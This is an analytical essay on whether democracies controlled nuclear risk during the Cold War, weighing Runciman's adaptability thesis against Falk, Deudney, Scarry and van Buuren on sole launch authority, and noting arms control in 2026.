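# Can democracy coexist with existential risk? The Cold War as a test case

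## What it means for democracy to coexist with existential risk

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its allies, that followed the Second World War. Both sides had nuclear weapons for most of it, from the first Soviet test in 1949 until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In that period Americans elected a president ten times and Britons elected a House of Commons twelve times, and governments that lost gave up office. Over the same years, a handful of people in a few capitals acquired the power to destroy whole societies. By the 1960s, when both sides had intercontinental missiles in service, they could have done so in under an hour.

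Few people dispute either half of that record, but they disagree about what the two halves prove together. Some writers conclude that democracy can exist alongside a technology that could end civilisation, even without governing it. Others say that democracy survived only by giving up its most important decision. Still others say that elected leaders governed the weapons well enough, or that dangers on this scale call for stronger collective decisions than separate states can make. Much of the disagreement comes from the terms, since "existential risk", "democracy" and "coexist" can each mean several things.

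### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its modern sense in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He defined it as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined it more briefly as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover more than extinction. They include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, but exclude a disaster from which humanity does recover, however many people it kills.

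Whether nuclear war is an existential risk remains in dispute. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces the fear to scientists working on the first nuclear tests, who wondered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere but quickly dismissed the idea. Radioactive fallout from hydrogen bombs was harder to dismiss, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with such bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Since the 1980s the main concern has been nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years.

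Even a war that killed billions could leave survivors who might rebuild, especially in countries that grow their own food and are far from the targets. Ord takes the danger seriously, but he put the chance of an existential catastrophe through nuclear war in the next hundred years at only about one in a thousand. Bostrom thought that an all-out war between the superpowers might have been an existential catastrophe, but that one between India and Pakistan would not be.

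This doubt limits what the Cold War can show. If humanity would have recovered from a nuclear war, the period tested how democracies cope with the risk of their own annihilation, which is severe but different from the risk of human extinction. The difference matters less for understanding decisions made at the time, because nobody in office knew which kind of catastrophe they were risking.

### Democracy as control by citizens

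Some definitions of democracy include human rights, peace, or respect for life. Such a definition makes a weapon built to destroy cities undemocratic almost automatically, which leaves little to investigate. A procedural definition requires only that citizens can steer the government, whatever ends they choose. Under that definition, an electorate that votes for a larger arsenal governs itself as much as one that votes to disarm.

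In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, the political scientist van Buuren describes three ways citizens can steer policy. They can elect representatives, which gives them real power only if they can remove those representatives, choose between distinct candidates and learn enough to judge them. They can apply organised pressure through parties, unions, lobbies and protest movements, such as Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which Russell helped to found. They can also take part in decisions directly, by referendum or in a citizens' assembly. In 1982, for example, voters in several American states approved ballot measures for a freeze on nuclear arsenals.

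For a decision to be democratic, at least one of these routes must give citizens meaningful power over it. All of them depend on political freedom, political equality and access to information. Organised pressure has a further problem, because a group with money or good connections can have far more influence than its size justifies. Van Buuren therefore counts pressure as democratic only when a group's power is roughly proportional to the number of people it represents.

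### Four questions inside one word

To say that democracy "coexisted" with nuclear weapons may be to answer any of these questions:

1. Did democratic institutions persist while the weapons existed?
2. Did citizens control the weapons, in the sense that they could shape decisions about them and hold someone answerable?
3. Did democracy make catastrophe less likely?
4. Can the arrangement last?

Persistence is the easiest part of coexistence to check. American and British democratic institutions lasted throughout the Cold War. France's Fourth Republic fell in 1958, but the war in Algeria brought it down, and the Fifth Republic also held elections.

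None of that settles whether nuclear weapons were under democratic control. Van Buuren calls nuclear-armed democracies "restricted" because they can decide democratically about other fields of policy but not about one part of the state's activity. Someone could fully accept that description and still say that democracy coexisted with the bomb, if they meant only that democracy persisted. Democratic control can apply to having weapons or to using them. Legislatures consent to having an arsenal when they approve defence budgets, but that does not mean they consent to firing it on a particular day. Citizens can exercise control by agreeing to a policy in advance or by punishing the people responsible afterwards, but after a nuclear war there might be no electorate left to punish them.

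Democratic control over nuclear weapons can also exist without safety, and safety without democratic control. *National Governance of Nuclear Weapons* (Born, 2007) gives two examples of nuclear weapons becoming an election issue: John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on an alleged "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 on Jimmy Carter's supposed softness on defence. Voters had a say in those years, and the winning candidates called for more military strength, which may have raised or lowered the chance of war. Conversely, a few prudent officials who did not answer to voters might have kept the danger low. Survival alone is not evidence in democracy's favour, because the undemocratic Soviet Union also got through the period without launching a nuclear attack. Crediting democracy with the outcome requires explaining what a less democratic West would have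 done differently.

The last question is about duration. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war had a one per cent chance of starting in any given year, with each year independent of the others. The chance of getting through *n* years is then 0.99 raised to the power *n*. That comes to about 66 per cent for the 42 years from 1949 to 1991, 37 per cent for a century, and 5 per cent for three centuries. An arrangement that would probably survive the Cold War can therefore still be almost certain to fail if people keep it long enough. The real yearly probability is unknown, and it surely varied.

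### How deterrence was supposed to work

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Governments leaned on it because they had no reliable way to destroy ballistic missiles in flight. Stripped down, the reasoning fits on one line. A government that is thinking of attacking expects some gain, *G*. It believes that its victim will retaliate with probability *p*, and that retaliation would do damage *D*. It holds back when

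*p* × *D* > *G*.

Hydrogen bombs make *D* so large that even a modest *p* should be enough to deter an attack. But an attacker might push *p* towards zero by destroying the victim's weapons before the victim can use them. A first strike is a nuclear attack on an enemy that has not yet used nuclear weapons, though strategists often reserve the term for an attack meant to disarm the enemy. A second strike is the retaliation. Deterrence depends on a second strike remaining possible after the first, or at least on the attacker believing that it will.

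Cold War governments tried to guarantee this in two ways. They could build forces that would survive an attack, such as submarines hidden at sea or missiles in hardened silos. Or they could plan to launch their missiles on warning, before the incoming ones arrived, which left minutes to decide. Only retaliation was this urgent. Van Buuren cites a 1985 American estimate that Washington could have taken two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet forces attacked Europe. The claim that speed forces one person to make the launch decision therefore applies to second strikes, and most strongly to those launched on warning.

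The inequality assumes an attacker who calculates, and it does not cover false alarms or accidents. It also hides a problem with *p*. Once an attack has come, deterrence has failed and retaliation will not bring anyone back, so a government must convince its enemy that it would retaliate even though it might then have no good reason to. Van Buuren calls this a form of collective bluff and thinks it draws democracies into deception, since a government cannot tell its own voters that the threat is hollow without also telling the enemy. Any democracy that keeps an arsenal has in effect accepted that deterrence prevents at least some attacks and that this benefit outweighs the danger of owning the weapons.

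### Who could give the order

In the United States, the authority to use nuclear weapons lay with the president. At first, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian commission stored the weapons, and only the president could authorise their transfer to the military, as happened in 1950 after the Korean War broke out. Custody later passed to the military. As a safeguard, the government adopted permissive action links, electronic locks that need a code which, by Born's account, military personnel can receive only on the president's authority. A case known as the "football", which holds access codes and launch options, stays close to the president at all times.

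The United States would have ordered a response to a Soviet attack roughly as follows. Warning centres would report incoming missiles and the time remaining. The president would consult advisers if there was time, choose from a set of prepared options and prove his identity with a code. Military commanders would turn the choice into a coded message, and the crews would authenticate it and fire. Advisers could object but had no legal veto, because the president had "sole authority", the legal power of one person to order the use of nuclear weapons.

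Sole authority could fail, however, because a Soviet strike on Washington might kill the president before any order went out. Presidents therefore authorised certain commanders in advance to launch in circumstances that the civilian leadership had specified. Declassified documents show that this pre-delegation took place under Dwight D. Eisenhower and Kennedy, and Born reports that it supposedly continued until the late 1980s. In the worst case, an unelected officer could have made the decision to launch. Born also notes that command over nuclear release passes down in a different order from the constitutional line of presidential succession.

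Britain left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the prime minister, who needed no vote in Parliament. In a practice that goes back to the Cold War, each new prime minister handwrites a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each missile submarine, saying what to do if an attack has wiped out the British government. The letter stays in a safe on board. The options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the choice to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened. Deterrence can survive an order not to retaliate as long as nobody in Moscow can read it, but the same secrecy prevents voters from learning what their leader decided and judging it.

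In France, a decree of January 1964 gave the president, whom voters elected directly from 1965 onwards, the authority to order a nuclear launch. Van Buuren notes that two military officials must verify the execution of a launch order. This checks whether the order is genuine but gives no say to parliament or anyone else outside the chain of command.

Sharing control of nuclear weapons among more people does not necessarily make that control more democratic. Born found in 2007 that Russia's president, unlike the American president, shared control of the release codes with the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Critics call the concentration of the launch decision in one person or a very small group "nuclear monarchy", and by that description elected and unelected governments look much alike.

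### A short chronology, 1945 to 1991

- 1945: The United States tests the first atomic bomb in July and destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.
- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first bomb.
- 1952–53: Britain becomes the third nuclear power. The United States and then the Soviet Union test thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs.
- 1955: Russell, Einstein and others publish their manifesto. The Pugwash Conferences, which bring together scientists from both blocs, follow in 1957.
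- 1960: France tests its first bomb. China follows in 1964.
- 1962: The Cuban missile crisis brings the superpowers close to war.
- 1963: The Partial Test Ban Treaty ends American, Soviet and British tests above ground and under water.
- 1968: The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature. It recognises five nuclear powers and commits its members to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race.
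- 1972: The superpowers agree their first limits on long-range missiles and on missile defences.
- 1983: American intermediate-range missiles begin to arrive in Western Europe amid mass protests.
- 1985: Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declare that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the declaration with helping to prepare the treaties that came after it.
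- 1987: The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminates a whole category of American and Soviet missiles.
- 1991: The two sides sign START I, which cuts their long-range arsenals. In December the Soviet Union dissolves.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the American bomb project, rated the danger throughout these years with its "Doomsday Clock". The clock stood at three minutes to midnight after the Soviet atomic test of 1949, at two in 1953 and at seventeen in 1991. The settings record how the danger looked to experts who followed it closely, rather than measuring the danger itself.

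### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, including 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States own almost 86 per cent of the total, while China has about 620 warheads and is adding more. The 2010 New START treaty limited Washington and Moscow to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on either country's strategic deployments (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Vladimir Putin had offered to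 respect the limits for another year, but Donald Trump refused and called for a new treaty. Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START* (2026) also reports that the treaty's American opponents complained it left too few weapons to deter Russia and China together. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement laid out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A day later Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin (Kommersant, 2026, *Рябков*). Some Cold War arrangements still operate, including an agreement to give notice of missile launches and round-the-clock risk reduction centres in both the United States and Russia,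 according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026).

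## The case that democracy survives beside the risk without controlling it

Democratic institutions persisted through the Cold War, and it is doubtful that citizens controlled the weapons. David Runciman, a historian of political ideas at Cambridge, accepts both points and thinks they are compatible. His book *How Democracy Ends* (2018) asks how an old and secure democracy might fail. In a chapter on catastrophe, he asks whether democracy might lose its vitality while nuclear war is still only a threat. He spends little time on whether a nuclear war would end democratic politics, since it obviously would.

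Runciman writes essays rather than proofs, so any version of his argument with numbered steps is a reconstruction. Pieced together from the book, his earlier work and his interviews, it goes roughly like this:

1. Democracies deal with problems by trial and error. They make more mistakes than other governments but also correct more, because elections, courts and a free press expose failures and force a change of course.
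2. This method needs failures that people can see and survive.
3. An existential catastrophe allows no second try.
4. So democracy cannot control an existential risk.
5. Yet Western democracies lived under the threat of nuclear war for four decades and flourished.
6. So democracy can survive beside an existential risk that it does not control, for as long as the catastrophe does not happen.

The unqualified wording of step 4, "democracy cannot control existential risk", comes from *[Review and notes] How Democracy Ends*, a reader's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the same notes, Runciman quotes Bostrom in support. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that democracies would find it "difficult to act decisively" until they had seen the danger demonstrated, and that waiting for that is too dangerous because the demonstration might be the end of everything. Bostrom's claim is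 weaker than step 4, since he says "difficult" rather than "cannot".

Step 5 is close to what Runciman told Joshua Cohen in an interview for *Boston Review*. He called the nuclear age "the big counter-example and the big puzzle" because democracy "thrived under those conditions", and he dated democracy's glory days to between 1947 and 1989. In his account, the Cold War shows that democracy can live beside the danger, but he also has to explain it because he suspects that democracies freeze when the survival of the species is at stake.

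The American political scientist Robert Dahl's 1953 essay "Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process" reaches step 4 by another route. Dahl was worried about secrecy and expertise, because a small circle of officials, scientists and legislators made atomic policy and the citizens who should have judged it knew too little to do so. He returned to the problem in a 1985 book. His complaint would apply to any large secret programme, whether or not it could end the world, while Runciman's steps 2 and 3 would still hold if the government published everything. Declassifying documents would therefore help with Dahl's problem, but it would not give a democracy the second try that Runciman's argument says it lacks.

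### Fear that once galvanised and now paralyses

Runciman adds a historical claim to this structural one. He writes in the preface that the prospect of disaster "once had a galvanising effect" but now "tends to be stultifying". In the interview with Cohen, he explained the change by pointing to total war. Fighting for national survival made problem-solving a task for the whole society, which tied citizens' demands to government action. He thinks climate change, nuclear war and runaway technology do not have that effect. They raise enormously technical questions, which pass to expert bodies that "hover above democracy", while the public voices its fears elsewhere, without result. *Reviewing politics*, the New Statesman's review of the book, gives the example of a recent Korean crisis, when some people thought nuclear war was imminent but democratic politics carried on much as before.

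The Cold War fits badly into this story. It took place in the century when disaster supposedly galvanised people, but nuclear war was already the kind of technical, expert-managed danger that supposedly paralyses them now. Cohen challenged Runciman on this by pointing to the disarmament movements of the 1980s, which Cohen thought had influenced policy. Runciman replied that Cold War protesters had an obvious target in the leaders of two superpowers, whereas the nuclear threat is now "massively dispersed" and people find it harder to see how to work on it. This reply is only partly convincing. More states have the bomb than in 1962, but Russia and the United States still own most of the warheads, so a protester who wanted to reduce the world's arsenals would still have mostly the same targets.

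Runciman may also have misidentified what makes democracies respond. The disasters he calls galvanising, such as world war and economic collapse, were already hurting people when democracies acted, whereas a nuclear war between the superpowers never happened. If electorates act when they feel harm, then Bostrom's remark applies to both centuries, and we need not suppose that democracies have lost an ability they once had.

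### The confidence trap

Runciman had already described a mechanism for this kind of drift in *The Confidence Trap* (2013), a history of democracy in seven years of crisis: 1918, 1933, 1947, 1962, 1974, 1989 and 2008. He took the central idea from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s. Tocqueville at first thought democracy was chaos, but by the time he left he thought it worked better than it looked. He concluded that a democracy seems to be failing at any moment but does not get stuck with its mistakes over the long run.

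The year 1918 shows democracies surviving a crisis but failing to control what followed. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in December 2013, Runciman recalled that for the first half of that year many people in the Western capitals thought democratic politicians were no match for German generals. The war then turned and the democracies won because they could change course, he argued, but for the same reason they failed to hold on to what they had won. He admitted that this account was "slightly cartoonish". He also concluded from it that democracies can experiment with autocracy and come back, while autocracies cannot safely experiment with democracy. Sole authority over nuclear weapons looks like an experiment with autocracy, since it gives one person in an elected government the power to order their use, but the United States has not ended it.

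Democracies fall into the trap by surviving crises. Each time one gets through a crisis, its citizens have more reason to believe that it will get through the next, so they put off repairs and unsolved problems pile up. *Flirting Disaster*, a review in the *Journal of Democracy*, quotes Runciman comparing this to a game of chicken: "Until they get really bad, we need not adapt". He adds that such games are harmless until they go wrong and become lethal. Confidence can also make politicians reckless. If they are sure that the system can survive anything, they may feel free to shut it down to make a point, which is how Runciman saw the American fights over public debt.

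Runciman does not think democracies can decide to be less confident, because they need confidence to function. He also does not hope for a crisis bad enough to make them act. He told his audience that anyone who wants things to get a bit worse so that they can get better is being complacent in the most extreme way. He finished the book leaning "only slightly" towards pessimism, because a century of wrong predictions that democracy was doomed should make anyone wary of making another.

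Adaptation also takes time. With climate change, Runciman said, the delay between cause and effect may be so long that democracies recognize the danger too late, while other emergencies may leave only 20 to 40 minutes. He contrasted these with the crises before 2008, when "on the whole" there was time. His list of those crises includes 1962, which fits that description poorly. The political crisis over Cuba lasted nearly two weeks, long enough to improvise, but a president deciding whether to launch missiles on warning would have had minutes. At best, then, democratic adaptability could have helped leaders avoid facing that decision, but it could not have helped them make it.

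Complacency about nuclear weapons seems to come and go with events. In theory, it should be harder to escape than complacency about public debt. People learn from a painful debt crisis, but every year without nuclear war looks like a success for deterrence, and a nuclear war might leave nobody to learn from it. If this were the only influence on public opinion, fear would have faded steadily as the years without a nuclear war added up. Yet in 1983, more than twenty years after the Cuban missile crisis, mass protests greeted the new American missiles in Western Europe.

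### What happened in October 1962

Runciman's chapter on 1962 deals with both the nuclear danger and the confidence trap. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, puts the American arsenal at about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet one at about 3,000.

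Runciman accepts that citizens did not run the Cuban missile crisis. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books review of *The Confidence Trap*, he describes "two cloistered political elites, sweating it out in smoky rooms". But he thinks democratic politics still affected the outcome indirectly, in two ways. First, the columnist Walter Lippmann suggested in print that the Americans give up their missiles in Turkey in exchange for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev wrongly assumed that Lippmann was speaking for the White House and took the idea as an offer, so a free press accidentally sent a useful signal. Second, Kennedy was worried about the midterm elections in November. Runciman thinks this helped, even though it looks like the worst sort of short-termism. Public opinion ruled out some of Kennedy's options, which made it easier for him to decide and "made him harder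 to outmaneuver".

The second point follows sound bargaining logic, since a negotiator who visibly cannot give way leaves the other side to do it. But the same constraint helped to produce the crisis. Bernstein quotes Kennedy telling his advisers on 16 October that he had said the month before that he would not allow such missiles in Cuba, and adding, "Last month I should have said we don't care." Having made the promise, he thought that doing nothing would increase the danger. His public commitment made it hard for him to ignore missiles that he might otherwise have tolerated. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, finds it scandalous that the two governments went to the brink for relatively minor strategic and political gains.

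Public opinion also constrained only what the public could see. Kennedy privately promised to remove the missiles from Turkey if the Soviets kept the promise secret, and the popular story became that he had refused the trade. Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, had favoured such a trade, and the press blamed him for being soft. According to Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022), later accounts say that Kennedy conferred with the reporters as they wrote the story that damaged Stevenson. He then sent Stevenson a letter regretting the "unfortunate fuss". The article argues that such misrepresentations taught a generation of American policymakers the wrong lessons from the crisis, and arguably encouraged them to rely on force when they might have negotiated.

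This is a serious problem for step 1. Democracies are supposed to do well because they find out what went wrong and adjust, but after Cuba they adjusted to a false account of what had happened. Americans voted on 6 November, nine days after Khrushchev backed down. According to the University of Virginia's Center for Politics, the Democrats lost only four seats in the House of Representatives and gained a handful in the Senate, a far better result than presidents' parties usually get in midterms. Voters could reward or punish Kennedy for the settlement, but they did not know about its most important concession.

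The harshest criticism of Runciman comes from *runciman review* (2020), an unsigned blog essay. It objects that democratic processes "had nothing to do with the negotiations", which the executive ran in both capitals. It also criticizes Runciman for treating Kennedy as responding to Soviet aggression, when Kennedy had already backed an invasion of Cuba and the United States had put missiles in Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union. The essay is polemical, but former Kennedy advisers described the negotiations in a similar way. In Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, they called the peaceful outcome "fundamentally the achievement of two men", Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Khrushchev had never had to win a contested election.

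Most of this, including the secret deal between the two leaders, fits Runciman's claim that democracy survived without controlling the danger. But it undermines his explanation of why democracy survived, which is that democracies are especially adaptable. The Nation's *Mistakes Get Made* sums up the pattern in his book as "disaster is repeatedly if inadvertently averted". In 1962 that was as true of Moscow as of Washington. If both governments drifted into danger and then improvised a way out, the special adaptability of democracies cannot have made the difference.

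### From "did not" to "cannot"

Even if citizens did not control nuclear weapons during the Cold War, it does not follow that they could not have. In 1900 almost no country let women vote in national elections, but that did not prove democracies were incapable of it. To conclude that democracies cannot control nuclear weapons, Runciman needs steps 2 and 3, the claims that democracies learn from failure and that this failure is final.

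Those steps leave out the smaller events that can come before the catastrophe and that, unlike it, allow a second try. Hiroshima showed what one bomb could do to a city. Fallout from weapons tests was another warning, and it reached people who lived nowhere near a target. The Cuban crisis frightened both governments, and within a year they had set up a direct communications line and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. How much of that voters brought about is a separate question. But governments can act on warnings short of the catastrophe itself, so its finality does not prove that controlling it is impossible.

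Runciman's defenders have a decent reply from *The Confidence Trap*. People can learn from a near miss only if they know about it and interpret it correctly. The public did not know how the Cuban crisis had ended, and even an accurate account of a narrow escape can reassure people because the system survived. This argument seems better than the one about second tries, but it leads to a weaker conclusion, that democracies tend not to learn from near misses. The strength of that tendency depends partly on how much governments hide. Dahl complained about this secrecy in 1953, and a legislature can change it.

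Steps 2 and 3 also apply to other forms of government. A dictator gets no second try after a nuclear war. For the argument to count against democracy in particular, some other form of government has to be better at acting before the harm arrives. Runciman gives this idea some support. In his Carnegie talk he said that non-democratic governments often adapt faster in the moment, while democracies do better over the long run, and a nuclear crisis happens in the moment. But he does not trust rule by experts. Andy Fitch, interviewing him about *How Democracy Ends*, suggested that existential risks seem to demand technocratic, top-down management. Asked later about "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable, Runciman answered that it commits a society to one predicted future and may leave it with "the wrong experts providing perfectly plausible answers for the wrong questions". If he is right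 about experts as well as democracies, step 4 counts little against democracy in particular, because no government can manage an existential risk by trial and error.

The word "control" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either keeping a risk low or giving citizens a say in it. Steps 2 and 3 concern the first meaning. They give a reason to doubt that an electorate would prevent a nuclear war, but no reason to think it could not vote on how many warheads to build or whether one person should be able to order their use. Someone who extends that doubt to the second meaning will conclude that citizens might as well leave the subject alone, which Runciman does not recommend.

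Runciman's claims in interviews are more cautious than step 4. He told Fitch that the gulf between experts on existential risk and most of the public is "too wide", and that a politician who could connect those fears to ordinary politics would own the future. He said this would be difficult but "shouldn't be impossible". When Cohen pointed out that nobody in the early 1950s had predicted the civil rights movement, and that a future movement might be just as surprising, Runciman called the point "totally fair". He still thought it would be harder this time, because democratic institutions are weakening just as the problems get harder. Either change alone might be manageable. Under questioning, then, he defends a forecast about tired democracies in this century. The Cold War can support that forecast only indirectly, because by his account democracies were at their best then.

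In his later book *The Handover* (2023), he argues that modern people long ago gave much of their power to states and corporations, which he describes as artificial agents that can outlast and overpower the people who make them up. On that view, the bomb was an extreme case of an old arrangement, since citizens had already entrusted their safety to a state they could not easily control before it acquired nuclear weapons.

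### How much credit survival deserves

Step 5 depends on which democracies are in the sample. The political theorist John Keane, in *Two bob each way on democracy*, objects that *The Confidence Trap* neglects those that destroyed themselves between the world wars, such as Weimar Germany and Poland. When an audience at the Carnegie Council asked about differences between democracies, Runciman answered that he was writing only about those past a "confidence threshold", where democracy is so entrenched that citizens can hardly imagine losing it. This is a fair way to limit the claim, but it is hard to tell in advance which democracies have crossed the threshold. Runciman credits Tocqueville with correctly seeing that the United States had already crossed it in the 1830s. Yet *How Democracy Ends* says that American democracy failed its basic test once, about thirty years later, when the Southern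 states refused to accept Abraham Lincoln's election and went to war in 1861. If survival is the only reliable sign that a democracy is secure, the claim that secure democracies survive is circular.

Another objection is that survival is a low standard. The Los Angeles Review of Books asks how useful it is to stress how good democracies are at surviving "rather than what they are good for". Jacobin's *Muddling Through Isn't Enough* (2018) suggests that the sweeping programmes modern democracies seem to resist may be the key to their survival. Runciman agrees with more of this than his critics might expect. A main idea of *How Democracy Ends* is that democracy could "fail while remaining intact", and the book closes with an imagined presidential inauguration in 2053, at which everyone performs the ceremonies and the large problems go untouched. Cohen suggested that a minimalist would conclude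 from that scene that democracy had persisted. Runciman disagreed, saying that even on a minimal definition, a change of government has to change something that matters, and that democracy owes people both a voice and results.

Democracy's survival through the Cold War was still significant, because many people did not expect it. Lippmann worried in the late 1940s that democracies lacked the discipline for a long struggle with the Soviet Union. Fear of a nuclear attack could have given a government an excuse to cancel elections, or generals an excuse to take over. Neither happened in the United States or Britain. Americans voted on schedule in November 1962, little more than a week after the worst of the Cuban missile crisis. But there was no nuclear war, so the period does not show whether democracy could have survived one.

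Runciman calls the Cold War decades democracy's glory days because of what democratic governments achieved outside nuclear policy, above all a mix of prosperity, rights and real political choice that he thinks may have been a historical exception. Democracy did worse on nuclear weapons by his own standard, since citizens took part in the ceremony of choosing a president but had little say in what the president might do. According to the reader's notes, he also discusses people who think democracy ended with the creation of the atomic bomb, because it took the greatest power over the future out of ordinary people's hands. His idea that a democracy can fail while remaining intact supports their view more than his praise for the period would suggest.

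## The case that nuclear weapons took a decisive power away from democracies

Richard Falk, an international lawyer who taught at Princeton, argued in *Nuclear Weapons and the End of Democracy* (1982) that nuclear weapons fundamentally damage democracy just by existing. In his view, a political leader with a few close advisers had gained almost unlimited power to start a nuclear war, and such leaders took it for granted that citizens could have no part in the decision. If he is right, democracy coexisted with existential risk in name only, because elections continued but gave voters no control over the most important decision their government could make.

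Falk concluded that citizens could recover democracy in their own states only by reducing nuclear weapons and eventually abolishing them. He also concluded that anyone who opposed the weapons on moral grounds would end up questioning the legitimacy of the governments that held them. In a related essay in his selected writings, Falk (2019) adds that American voters who want a lower risk of nuclear war can hardly turn that wish into policy, because bureaucracies control national security. He therefore thought most of the peace movement was pursuing remedies that could achieve very little.

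The argument depends on whether a power that nobody uses can take anything away from people. Falk's claim makes most sense in the terms of republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit, who hold that a person living under someone else's unchecked power is unfree even if the powerful person happens to be kind, since everything depends on his staying that way. On this view, a record of restraint does not refute the claim. Someone who judges governments by what they do will disagree, and say that citizens lost nothing because presidents could have ended civilisation but did not.

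### Nuclear despotism and thermonuclear monarchy

The political scientist Daniel Deudney calls the arrangement "nuclear despotism". Doyle (2013), in *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism*, quotes the central passage from Deudney's book *Bounding Power*, which gives three reasons why nuclear explosives are "intrinsically despotic". The decision to use them is made very quickly, one person makes it, and nobody represents the affected groups at that moment. Deudney adds that this despotism also makes nuclear war more likely, because a lone individual is fallible and corruptible.

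He concedes that none of this has produced "full spectrum political despotism", because leaders of nuclear-armed states still face voters, courts and legislatures. The explanation is that nuclear deterrence needs few people, so the state can leave the rest of society alone. A large conventional war needs millions of soldiers and workers, and a state that mobilises them acquires far-reaching power over everyone. This competes with Runciman's account of why democracy flourished in the Cold War. Perhaps nuclear weapons protected democracy by sparing Western countries from becoming permanent garrisons, but also took a power away from it, because citizens lost their say in whether the state went to war once it no longer needed them to fight.

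Doyle uses Deudney's argument against the philosopher John Rawls, who thought liberal democracies should keep some nuclear weapons to deter "outlaw states". Doyle argues that to protect its constitution from such enemies, a government has to set aside the part that makes the president share war powers with Congress. He guesses that Rawls would have replied that a nuclear attack is the supreme emergency, and that constitutional safeguards are worthless once the society they protect is gone. That is a reasonable defence of setting the safeguard aside, but it accepts that the safeguard is lost. Deudney does not think that states have to go on without it. As Craig describes in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Deudney proposes mutual restraint and strong arms control institutions rather than a world state.

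Elaine Scarry, a professor of aesthetics at Harvard, brought the argument to a wider readership in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio" because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* sets out her view that the American Constitution places two checks on war. Congress has to declare it, and then enough citizens have to be willing to fight it. Scarry says soldiers sometimes refuse. About 250,000 deserted from the Southern armies in the American Civil War, and Winston Churchill complained after the First World War that his soldiers would not let him intervene in Russia. She argues that a nuclear strike bypasses both checks, because it leaves Congress no time to vote and needs too few people for anyone's refusal to matter.

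Scarry is less convincing when she blames the bomb for the general decline of Congress. She notes that Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of atomic weapons. Kirkus Reviews objected that she neither explains how the authorisations Congress has passed since 1941 differ in substance from declarations nor separates the effects of nuclear weapons from those of other causes. Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress, and the threat of an incoming missile did not force him to, since no country yet had missiles that could cross an ocean. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a Washington think tank, raised a similar doubt about the writer Garry Wills, who also traced the overgrown presidency to the bomb. It questioned whether excessive secrecy and reckless interference abroad would stop if every nuclear weapon disappeared, and they probably would not. But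 Scarry's narrower claim survives these criticisms, because neither Congress nor the population had a way to stop a nuclear strike.

### Speed and the single decision-maker

Van Buuren gives the fullest and most useful version of the case, because she asks whether each loss of democratic power was caused by the weapons or chosen by governments. She begins with the decision to use the weapons, which every nuclear-armed state that researchers have been able to study leaves to the executive. Organised groups and ordinary citizens have no part in it, so the only democratic link is the leader's election, if there was one. Governments usually defend this arrangement by saying the decision must be made quickly.

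The defence works well for retaliation against an attack in progress, because no legislature could meet in time. An intercontinental missile reaches its target about 30 minutes after launch. Warning the president and passing on an order take up much of that time, and the Carnegie Endowment estimates that this leaves five minutes for the decision.

If Soviet tanks had been breaking through in West Germany and Washington had been thinking of using nuclear weapons first, it would have had two or three days to decide, according to the 1985 estimate that van Buuren takes from the legal scholar Peter Raven-Hansen. Congress could have met and voted in that time, as it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. An open debate might have tempted Moscow to strike American weapons before anyone could use them, but a small group of discreet legislators or judges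 could have taken part in the decision. There might have been less time if an army had faced imminent defeat, though still much more than five minutes. The president had sole authority over first use too, but the need for a quick decision cannot justify that, which is why some bills to limit sole authority are aimed at first use.

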